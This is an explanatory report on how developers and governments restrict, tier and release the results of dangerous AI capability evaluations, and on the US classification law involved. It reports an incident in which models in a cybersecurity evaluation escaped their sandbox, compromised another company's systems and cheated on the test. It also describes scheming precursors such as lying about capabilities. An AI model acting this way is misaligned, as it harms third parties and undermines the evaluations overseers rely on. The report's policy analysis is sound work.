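# Restricting and Releasing the Results of Dangerous AI Capability Evaluations

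## What dangerous capability evaluations reveal, and why some results are restricted

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations typically cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself or evade human control. AI developers test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organizations also run evaluations. The results help developers decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and how heavily to guard it.

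The results can also be dangerous, because attackers may be able to use what a test shows about how a model could help them. Testers therefore have to decide how much to publish, who can see the rest, and how long to withhold it.

A capability can be impressive without being dangerous. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger depends heavily on who uses it. A model that explains laboratory technique may add little for a trained virologist but help a novice considerably, though the novice still lacks a laboratory. A good evaluation therefore identifies which obstacle the model removes and for whom, information that would also be useful to an attacker.

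### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes benchmarks as easy to repeat, usually automated, and comparable across models. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio measures how well a model can troubleshoot problems in laboratory procedures. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a person could use it.

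In a red-teaming exercise, experts act as adversaries, questioning the model and adapting to its answers as they look for harmful output or ways around its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. For some categories of malicious request, the effort experts needed to find them differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

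A human uplift study measures how people perform with a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Researchers typically assign participants at random to use either the model or an ordinary internet connection, then compare the two groups' performance. In one such comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, however. CSIS sets this result beside a laboratory trial with 153 participants, and either one alone would give the wrong impression. In the trial, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

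To simulate a cyberattack, testers build a practice network, known as a cyber range, give the model tools and a goal, and record how far it gets. Such tests can lead to attacks on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, OpenAI's preliminary account is that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A complete transcript of such a run would contain the working steps of a real intrusion.

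### What an evaluation leaves behind

A single evaluation produces several kinds of material that could be published or withheld, and well-intentioned readers can learn different things from each.

| Part of the result | What it contains | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | The conclusion, such as whether the model crosses a risk threshold | Whether the developer's decision fits the conclusion |
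| Scores | Numerical performance, with uncertainty and human comparisons | How strong the evidence is |
| Tasks | Questions, exercises and answer keys | Whether the test resembles the real obstacle |
| Transcripts | The record of what the model wrote and did | Whether a failure was inability or refusal |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools and extra training that draw out the model's full ability | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
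| Threat model | Who would do the harm, by what route, with what resources | Whether the test addresses a plausible danger |
| Specific weaknesses | A particular way past a particular model's safeguards | What needs repair |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, includes an example report in which the testers register a cutoff in advance. They treat a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. They treat a higher score as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and as a reason to test further. Without the cutoff and the reasoning behind it, the score would mean very little to anyone outside the company.

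Some parts of an evaluation are more hazardous to disclose than others, and the Forum has sorted them into three tiers of disclosure for biology. The sorting depends on the kind of harm.

### How a true finding can do harm

"Information hazard" is the usual term for the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), leaving aside false information, which also does harm.

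Bostrom distinguished several ways in which hazardous information can spread. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous without any details, because a capable reader can work them out. Merely pointing to a potent possibility creates an attention hazard, even if the possibility is already in the open literature. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, so whoever singles out the most promising few has done part of the search.

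Removing dangerous details from evaluation results does not remove every risk. Tasks and transcripts can contain data hazards, which an editor can redact. But a headline finding that names a type of attack in which a model proved unexpectedly helpful may draw attention to that attack, even with no details to redact. Concealment can draw attention too. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and he cited *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are.

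*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the proliferation of dangerous capabilities as its first concern about testing AI models for them. Results could demonstrate a new offensive technology and so encourage others to invest in it. The paper cites a remark about the atomic bomb in the 1940s, that no secret about it was worth more than the fact that someone could build one. Test datasets carry a more practical risk, because someone else could train a model on them to make it better at what the test measures. Elicitation techniques could help a bad actor get the same performance from a similar model, and the paper recommends the most caution with techniques that took creativity, expertise or long experimentation to find. Models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous, in order to study them, are also a proliferation risk.

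Shevlane and colleagues also worried that sharing results could cause harm through competition, even without a malicious reader. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, so competitors can use a test result to judge how good a forthcoming product is. A rival may rush its own release, or discover that it has fallen behind and cut safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell one another only when a model passes certain high thresholds, and withhold the details until deployment. They wanted alignment problems, meaning a model's tendency to behave in ways its makers did not intend, reported promptly and more openly.

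This reasoning is careful, but it rests on analogy and on the incentives of the people involved. Shevlane and colleagues cite no case in which a published AI evaluation led to an attack. The lack of an example offers little reassurance when the potential harm is very large, but it is still a reason to ask exactly what any given restriction prevents.

### Trade secrets and spoiled tests

Companies also withhold results for reasons unrelated to public danger. Bostrom treated losing intellectual property to a competitor as a separate hazard from strengthening an enemy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to publish evaluation information while minimizing information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive material. The assessment also asks for more detailed redaction criteria in advance, since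 companies otherwise redact at their own discretion.

Another reason for restriction is contamination. If test questions appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well because that data included the answers. A developer could also deliberately train on the questions to pass an audit. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended keeping some tests private. But the questions in such a test may be harmless, and protecting them seldom requires withholding everything about the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that a developer can publish a single example question and keep most of the benefit of a private benchmark.

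These grounds should be labelled separately because they justify different restrictions. A company can show a trade secret to a government tester under a confidentiality agreement, and the secret may lose its value once the product is on sale. A benchmark needs to be kept out of training data only as long as someone is using it. Neither fact helps determine when a method of attack becomes safe to publish. In practice, the grounds are sometimes given together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards in a single sentence as reasons to keep training data private. An outsider cannot tell from such a list which reason justifies the restriction, or whether the restriction should end when one of the reasons no longer applies.

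Developers should not restrict a result just because it is embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that would let a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable.

### What secrecy costs

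The most obvious drawback of withholding details is that outsiders cannot check a safety claim. Reed and colleagues used the STREAM criteria to compare three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included an example question for its chemical and biological benchmarks, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The Claude report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons too vaguely for readers to tell whether it tested factual recall or planning ability. The Gemini report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues supplied them, the model scored higher than experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

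All three reviewers had also helped to write STREAM. The reports predate STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring an agreed standard. Still, many of the missing details would have posed little danger if published. A human comparison score, for example, would not help a terrorist. McCaslin and colleagues partly blame commercial deadlines for weak testing and review. They also cite the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years when nobody outside the company could inspect the evidence.

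Restricting results also hurts defenders. Published results give them time to build safeguards before a capability becomes common. McCaslin and colleagues consider this most important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer can rarely undo such a release. Defenders also often need the same details that would help an attacker. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events to understand what OpenAI's models had done.

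Other evaluators also repeat mistakes they have not heard about. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on its harder recommended version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. Reed and colleagues could work this out because OpenAI had stated which format it used. Threat models benefit from the same scrutiny. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that outside readers may notice a danger the original team overlooked.

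Whether these costs outweigh the hazards depends partly on what the test found. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since such a result exposes less and the public is being asked to rely on it. This argument is good but incomplete, because a model may fail a test when the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the ability. The evidence that they did try hard enough includes the elicitation techniques that Shevlane and colleagues would share only with caution.

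Partial disclosure eases the conflict. The UK institute publishes trends and withholds the details of high-risk tasks. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit sensitive details from its public report if it gives them to an independent body that attests to them in the report. Outside evaluators can also interpret their own findings better when they have access to a company's internal results, though *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists added security risk and extra work as drawbacks. If nothing is published, the public has nothing to judge by. Americans have been in this position with their own government's testing center since it stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

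### How a restriction ends

A restriction may outlast the reason for it. A release trigger is a date or event, fixed in advance, on which a restriction ends or someone must review it. Downgrading moves information to a lower level of restriction without necessarily making it public. In government, declassification ends classified status, which rests on a formal decision that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security. Decontrol ends the status of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard.

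Suppose a government laboratory finds a way past one model's safeguards and classifies its report as secret. It sets the release trigger at the repair of the flaw or twelve months, whichever comes first. The Forum lists both as points when such a finding might be shared more widely. The developer repairs the flaw in the fourth month, and the laboratory reviews the report and downgrades it to confidential, the next level down, so that more officials can read it. Later, the laboratory declassifies the report but keeps it under CUI rules because some pages contain the developer's business information. When that information is out of date, the laboratory decontrols the report. It still has no duty to publish the report, which stays in the files unless somebody decides to publish it.

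*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a form for every restriction. The form would state who could misuse the material and how, what harm might follow, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when or on what condition the committee will review the restriction. For every result, somebody has to decide who may see it now and what would change that decision.

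## Dividing a result into parts and assigning access tiers

If one page of an evaluation report is dangerous, withholding the whole report also hides the human comparison scores, the limitations and everything else a reader needs to judge the conclusion. Evaluators can avoid this by splitting the report and assigning each part to an access tier, which specifies who may see it and what conditions they must meet. Published schemes differ in whether they sort by the kind of information, the danger of the capability under test, or the manner of release.

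### Sorting by kind of information

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers for biological evaluations in March 2025. They cover 18 kinds of information. The general rule is that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the result |
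|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, methods and results of public benchmarks, participant profile, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, analysis methods, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis, elicitation methods |
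| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer or a national security agency | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as ones where access depends on the result. Its footnotes add two more, the biological sub-domain and the description of participants, which evaluators may describe less precisely if the findings are worrying. For example, main findings normally go to the public as a general level of risk, but a finding that confirms a particular new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish. A full threat model normally goes to the trusted network, but the Forum would keep it mostly private if the threat is very large. A specific weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has repaired it or a set period has passed.

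The advice on naming models is harder to follow. The Forum favors naming a model that is already public, even if this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help with the problem. The same brief later advises against naming any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model has to choose between the two recommendations.

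The experts also disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many favored publication because the methods help readers interpret a score and other testers reproduce it. Others worried that the details would help people misuse models. The Forum found too little consensus for publication, so it put elicitation in the trusted-network tier. As a compromise, it suggested that evaluators might publish how many hours they spent, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

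*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar line. It treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The Forum's compromise shows readers how much effort the testers made, but little about how skilful it was. Four hundred hours of testing would look the same in a public report whether the technique was good or poor. The tiers also reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, which have commercial reasons to keep their techniques private.

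### Sorting by distance from a red line

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) sorts capabilities by how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, break a dangerous capability down into precursors, the simpler skills it requires. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident. In the paper's example, a burglar must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and must be able to pick locks before robbing a vault.

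Pistillo and Stix arrange these precursors in zones leading up to the red line. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the lightest zone, the system can reason about itself. Closer to the red line, it can reason about who oversees it, then lie about its capabilities, and finally cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

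Under this proposal, a developer tells a national AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as its tests reveal it and before releasing the model. The institute then protects the information more heavily the closer the capability is to the red line, and may eventually mark it as controlled or classify it. Pistillo and Stix set aside the question of what the public should learn. For sharing between institutes, they suggest adopting the "tearline" used in intelligence work, which is a portion of a restricted report that gives the substance without the sources or methods.

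This approach gives institutes early warning and avoids heavy protection for reports about weak models. But it requires developers to agree on the red lines and the steps leading to them, which they have not done. The zones also suit a system acting alone better than one helping a person. If a model can do every step of an attack except one, an expert who can do the remaining step is already close to the red line.

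### Sorting by manner of release

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of research conduct called ECAISA in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It includes four levels of disclosure:

- **L0, public.** Researchers publish their code, the data they can legally share, the evaluation pipeline, aggregate results and a summary of what remains uncertain.
- **L1, public with redactions.** They publish the material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to someone's capability, and they log the reason.
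- **L2, controlled access.** They give sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who try to reproduce the result or break it.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce now that restricted material exists and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences are in place.

Dividing a result into parts with different access tiers is meant to make the evidence for a claim visible without spreading the capability. Navaie compares this to how pharmaceutical companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

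L2 limits who may see the material, while L3 sets a time for releasing it to everyone, so the levels do not steadily increase in secrecy as their numbering suggests. Researchers may need both for the same item, such as a weakness that vetted testers examine now and the public learns about once it is fixed. The scheme has no level for material that should never be released or whose existence should stay secret. Every restriction needs a public log entry naming the kinds of material withheld and the committee members who approved the restriction.

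### One report under all three schemes

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a practice network. With extra tools and training, the model completes every stage of a simulated intrusion except one, which leaves it just short of the developer's red line. The testers also find a way past its safeguards that nobody has fixed. The table shows where each part of their report would probably go. Placing the parts takes some interpretation, because the Forum wrote its tiers for biology, Pistillo and Stix wrote about sharing with safety institutes, and Navaie wrote about research papers.

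| Part of the report | Frontier Model Forum | Pistillo and Stix | ECAISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: just short of the red line | Public | Safety institute, strong protection | L0 |
| Scores and human comparison | Public in summary | Same | L0 |
| Example task | Public, with hazardous details removed | Same | L1 |
| Private task set | Private | Same | L2 |
| Transcripts | Trusted networks or private, depending on content | Same | L1 or L2 |
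| Elicitation methods | Trusted networks, with hours of effort public | Same | L2 |
| Threat model | Trusted networks | Same | L1, with a public summary |
| Unrepaired weakness | Private | Same | L3, with its existence public now |

ECAISA and the Forum disagree most about the unrepaired weakness. Under ECAISA, the developer would announce immediately that it was withholding something and explain why in general terms. The Forum would tell the public nothing until the weakness was repaired. It would tell the trusted network that a model can be exploited, but only if the message revealed neither the model nor the method.

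They also disagree about who may check the private tasks. The Forum would normally share them only with developers, evaluators and national security officials whose decisions they could affect, though a footnote allows some sharing with trusted networks. Navaie wants outside replicators to have them, because a claim nobody has tried to refute is weak evidence.

Pistillo and Stix treat every part of this report alike because they sort by capability. If an earlier version of the model had failed at the first stage of the intrusion, their column would change, and the institute could protect the whole report lightly, including the elicitation methods. But someone could use those methods on a stronger model next year. The Forum's tiers offer more protection here because elicitation methods normally go to the trusted network, although the test result can change that.

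The schemes work best together. Evaluators first need to divide the report by component, because a page of scores and a page of attack steps carry very different hazards. Distance from the red line can then determine how strongly to protect the restricted parts, and the ECAISA levels can determine the form in which each part is released. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar division for models of how harm might occur, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters reserved for trusted technical bodies. Some thought that the structure of such a model was often more useful to others and less sensitive than its exact numbers.

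### What a missing part reveals

When evaluators decide whether to publish a report based on its result, readers can infer something from a missing report. Suppose that 10 percent of models are dangerous, and that evaluators withhold reports on 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would withhold 90 of the 100 reports on dangerous models and 90 of the 900 reports on safe models. Half of the withheld reports would therefore concern dangerous models, so a reader who knows only that a report was withheld should raise the probability of danger from 10 percent to 50 percent.

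Publishing a report also reveals information about the model. Of the 820 published reports, only 10, or about 1.2 percent, concern dangerous models. In general, learning that a report was withheld multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the withholding rate for dangerous models divided by the rate for safe ones. Here that ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. The decision to publish or withhold stops leaking information only when the two rates are equal. Evaluators could equalize them by withholding 90 percent of the reports on safe models as well, but they would then hide 810 of those reports instead of 90.

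Dividing a report into parts can leak more precise information, because readers can see which parts are withheld. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to publish findings that point to an exploitable weakness until it is fixed. A reader who knows this advice and sees a report that names a model but omits the findings may guess that the model has an open weakness. When the findings appear, the reader may conclude that the weakness has been fixed. ECAISA's public log gives a similar clue if it lists attack details as withheld for one model but not for others.

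Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that refuse to answer some questions. Suppose a database has revealed that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carol is $100,000, and a user then asks for the highest between Ann and Ben. Any answer below $100,000 would expose Carol's salary. If the database refuses only in that case, the refusal exposes her salary too. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes a remedy called simulatable auditing, in which the decision to refuse depends on the questions so far and the answers already given, not on the answer to the new question. The user could have predicted the refusal and so learns nothing from it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Query Auditing* lecture slides, this approach provably leaks no information about the data values.

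American agencies do something similar when merely confirming that a record exists would cause harm, replying that they can "neither confirm nor deny" having it. The US Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2024) explains that such an agency ordinarily does not search for the record first. The court order in *GREENSPAN VS USA* (2025) quotes an FBI letter that describes its reply as a standard response from which the recipient should not infer whether records exist.

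An evaluator necessarily learns the result by running the test, but can set the publication rule before the test begins. The rule might be to publish the headline result and human comparison for every cyber evaluation, send transcripts and elicitation methods to a trusted network, and publish no tasks. If the evaluator follows this rule however the model performs, readers cannot infer anything about the model from a missing transcript.

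*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tested how well eight open-weight systems kept to their safety rules under attack. It reports an overall grade for each system and results pooled across systems for each category of harm, but withholds each system's results within each category. Because these results are withheld for every system, the missing figures cannot single out any one system.

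The main reason was that the automated judge made too many errors for Maple and colleagues to report proper margins. The choice was therefore uniform but not entirely fixed in advance. In later releases, they expect to keep pooling the results on indiscriminate weapons but to publish each system's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said that organizations responding to it would find them valuable. A rule like this can differ between subjects without revealing the results, because evaluators know the subject of a test before they know its result.

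A uniform public headline also helps, though its effect depends on what it contains. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one option in which the developer confirms only that an independent review took place. If every developer did this, the statement would reveal nothing about danger, but the paper acknowledges that outsiders would also have no way to judge whether the developer had dealt with any problems.

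Alternatively, the headline can deliberately tell the public about the danger by stating the conclusion, such as whether the model crossed the cyber threshold. If the evaluator's decision to withhold details then depends only on the headline, that decision reveals nothing more. The headline has to be broad enough to avoid an attention hazard, so it might give the level of cyber risk but not which type of attack the model was unexpectedly good at. For most evaluations, stating the conclusion is the better choice because it gives the public a usable fact and attackers little guidance.

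Rules fixed in advance may not suit unexpected findings. The Forum made its tiers depend on results partly because safety research may reveal weaknesses that nobody expected. An evaluator can write a rule cautious enough to cover such surprises, but that rule will also withhold a lot of harmless material. The evaluator can instead allow emergency exceptions, but if these are invoked only after very bad results, anyone who notices one will learn more than they would from ordinary withholding. A standing delay before publication would let the evaluator deal with many surprises without visibly departing from the rule.

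Giving a reason for withholding a report can also reveal information. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose that the 90 missing reports on safe models all contain trade secrets and are labelled that way. The probability that a missing report labelled as a hazard concerns a dangerous model would then rise from 50 percent to 100 percent. The US Department of Justice cites a court's concern that if the FBI had to name the legal exemption behind a refusal, that alone might give a criminal organization the information it wanted.

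Evaluators can still label trade secrets and hazards separately if they assign the labels to kinds of material before testing and tell only an overseer why they withheld a particular result.

### When harmless parts become sensitive together

Compilation is the problem of items that are harmless separately but sensitive in combination. Under the Forum's tiers, the name of a tested model is normally public, and the fact that some unnamed model can be exploited may go to the trusted network. Together, they reveal that a particular model has an exploitable weakness, and that information belongs in the private tier. A member of the trusted network who hears that one recently tested model has a flaw can identify the model if only one public report has come out that month, without seeing any private-tier information.

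Publishing an average can reveal information in the same way. Suppose an evaluator gives eight systems the same questions and publishes only their average failure rate, 20 percent. The eight rates must add up to 160 percentage points. If seven developers later announce their systems' rates, which add up to 90 points, anyone can work out that the eighth system failed 70 percent of the time.

The pieces may also come from different publishers. One evaluator might list scores by task number, another might describe the numbered tasks, and a developer might mention which scores improved after a certain kind of training. A patient reader could combine these into a sensitive document even though none of the publishers released one.

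According to FOIA Wiki, American agencies have addressed this problem with a "compilation theory," which they have relied on to refuse to confirm or deny that they hold collections of information, even when the information is unclassified. Evaluators must check a proposed release against everything already public about the model, and set the tier by what a reader could learn from the combination. They also need to be careful with early releases, because a harmless figure released today may limit what they can safely release next year. Maple and colleagues treated each publication decision as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result.

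Giving different readers different parts of a result reduces the risk. Some participants at the workshop on risk modelling suggested sharing different threat models with different audiences, depending on their security clearance or legal mandate. The drawback is that fewer people can see how the parts fit together, which leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Compilation can also become an excuse for withholding anything, because almost any fact might be dangerous when combined with some other, unidentified fact. An evaluator who relies on this argument should therefore have to tell an overseer which other pieces are involved and what they would reveal together. Otherwise, evaluators could withhold even the human comparison scores from the public report.

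### Claims that a model lacks a capability

Some Forum experts argue that claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability should be published more fully than findings of danger. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this argument by observing that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. Developers use such claims to justify releasing a model, but may publish only a summary of the tests behind them.

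Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as their example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure they had seen. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies including the UK AI Security Institute published evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

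Under one proposal, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would limit how strong a claim a paper can make according to how much access its authors give to the evidence. Authors would publish their evidence by default. If publication would create a material risk, they would show the evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If even confidential review were impossible, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers would also check the choice of tier, so that authors could not avoid scrutiny by overstating the hazard.

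This principle is sound, but it doesn't require developers to publish all the evidence behind a claim of inability. The invented model failed at only one stage of the intrusion, so a complete report would show an attacker which stage was missing and how well the model handled the rest. The argument that claims of inability expose less is more convincing for a model that failed at the beginning. A developer can safely publish more about a model that fell far short of the red line than about one that nearly reached it.

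A finding of inability may also be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warned in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Better elicitation might reveal the capability a few months later, after a full public report had already spread the tasks and techniques used to test for it. The same uncertainty makes outside scrutiny more valuable, because a mistaken claim of inability could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

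Fuller publication can also make withholding more revealing. If developers publish long reports on safe models and almost nothing on dangerous ones, readers can infer from a short report that a model is dangerous. This does little harm if every report already states its conclusion in a headline, but it would defeat the purpose of withholding if the developer meant to keep the finding secret.

The case for greater openness is strongest for evidence that lets readers judge the test without repeating it. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should publish the cutoff it set in advance, the human comparison scores, how much elicitation it did and of what general kind, and what would change its conclusion. It can give the tasks, transcripts and detailed techniques to an independent reviewer. If it will not allow such a review, it should claim only that the model failed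 the developer's tests, and leave open whether the model has the capability.

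## Choosing a legal basis: classification, controlled information or private agreement

Anyone who has a transcript is free to publish it, even if it has been assigned to a restricted tier, unless they have a legal duty not to. That duty can come from government classification, the rules on controlled unclassified information, or a contract. These regimes differ in who can impose them, what that person has to show, whom they bind and what the penalties are for a breach. Most of the government's rules don't cover a company's own test results unless the government has some stake in them.

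### Classification under Executive Order 13526

In the United States, classification rests almost entirely on presidential orders, currently the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an announcement by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives. The announcement mentions no amendment to the order.

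An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other presidential designees, and officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall within one of eight categories. The official must also determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

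Several of the categories suit AI evaluations. One covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and another covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. A third covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, and Pistillo and Stix cite it when they argue that findings about dangerous AI capabilities may qualify. A commercial chatbot is not obviously such a system, so an official would have a stronger case by describing what the model could help someone do to a power grid or a military network.

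Information is Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts which level applies must choose the lower one. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. A developer therefore cannot properly ask an agency to classify a poor safety result merely to protect the developer's business.

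The order suits a report divided into parts. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. They may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the items together reveal an additional connection that meets the tests for classification.

The order's penalties apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Those who disclose classified information knowingly, willfully or negligently may face a reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access. Officials who classify information improperly may face the same penalties. Criminal penalties come from separate statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act, which protects information relating to the national defense and carries up to ten years in prison for many unauthorized disclosures. The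 order's penalties don't cover an outsider who never agreed to protect the information, but the criminal statutes may still apply.

### Can the government classify a company's own test result?

The main obstacle to classifying AI evaluation results is the requirement that the government own, produce, commission or control the information. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model completed all but one stage of a simulated intrusion, paid for the test, ran it on its own computers and told no agency. No official could classify the result, however dangerous it was. The order's definition of "information" includes the same requirement, so a purely private finding falls outside the classification system.

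The answer changes if the government is involved. When an agency pays a developer to run the test, the developer produces the result for the government. A contractor who believes such a result needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. When a government laboratory runs the test, the government produces the result, and an authorized official can classify it. More results may be produced by or for the government under Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

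The order applies less clearly to a report that a developer voluntarily sends to a government institute. The order does not define "control," so it is unclear whether holding a copy is enough. An earlier presidential order defined control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. On that reading, an agency does not control a report merely because a company sent it one. A broader reading would include any copy whose circulation the agency can decide.

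Even on the broader reading, classification would apply only to the government's copy. The developer would still have its original report, based on its own work and stored on its own systems, and the order gives the government no power to stop the developer from publishing it.

If a developer agrees that an agency will decide who sees the results of a joint test, the agency has a much stronger claim to control them, and the developer is also bound by contract. Employees who read a classified government report remain bound by the terms on which they saw it, even if their company later finds the same weakness independently. The company may then need to show that its own report did not draw on what those employees had read. It can avoid much of this trouble by recording its findings before anyone on its staff sees the government's.

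### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Knight First Amendment Institute's September 2026 article *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls nuclear weapons information the most notable exception to a classification system otherwise governed by executive order. Congress created the category of Restricted Data for this information by statute, and Executive Order 13526 leaves that category to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

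The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who owns or produced the data, and it takes effect without anyone deciding to classify the data or marking it as classified. Lawyers therefore call such data "born secret."

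As a result, equally dangerous transcripts can differ in legal status. Suppose a developer privately tests its model on biological and nuclear weapons, and the model gives seriously hazardous answers on both. No official can classify the biological transcript under the executive order. But if the nuclear transcript contains weapon design data that the government has never declassified, it may be Restricted Data from the moment the model produces it. The developer may be unable to tell, because checking would require knowing what the government still keeps secret.

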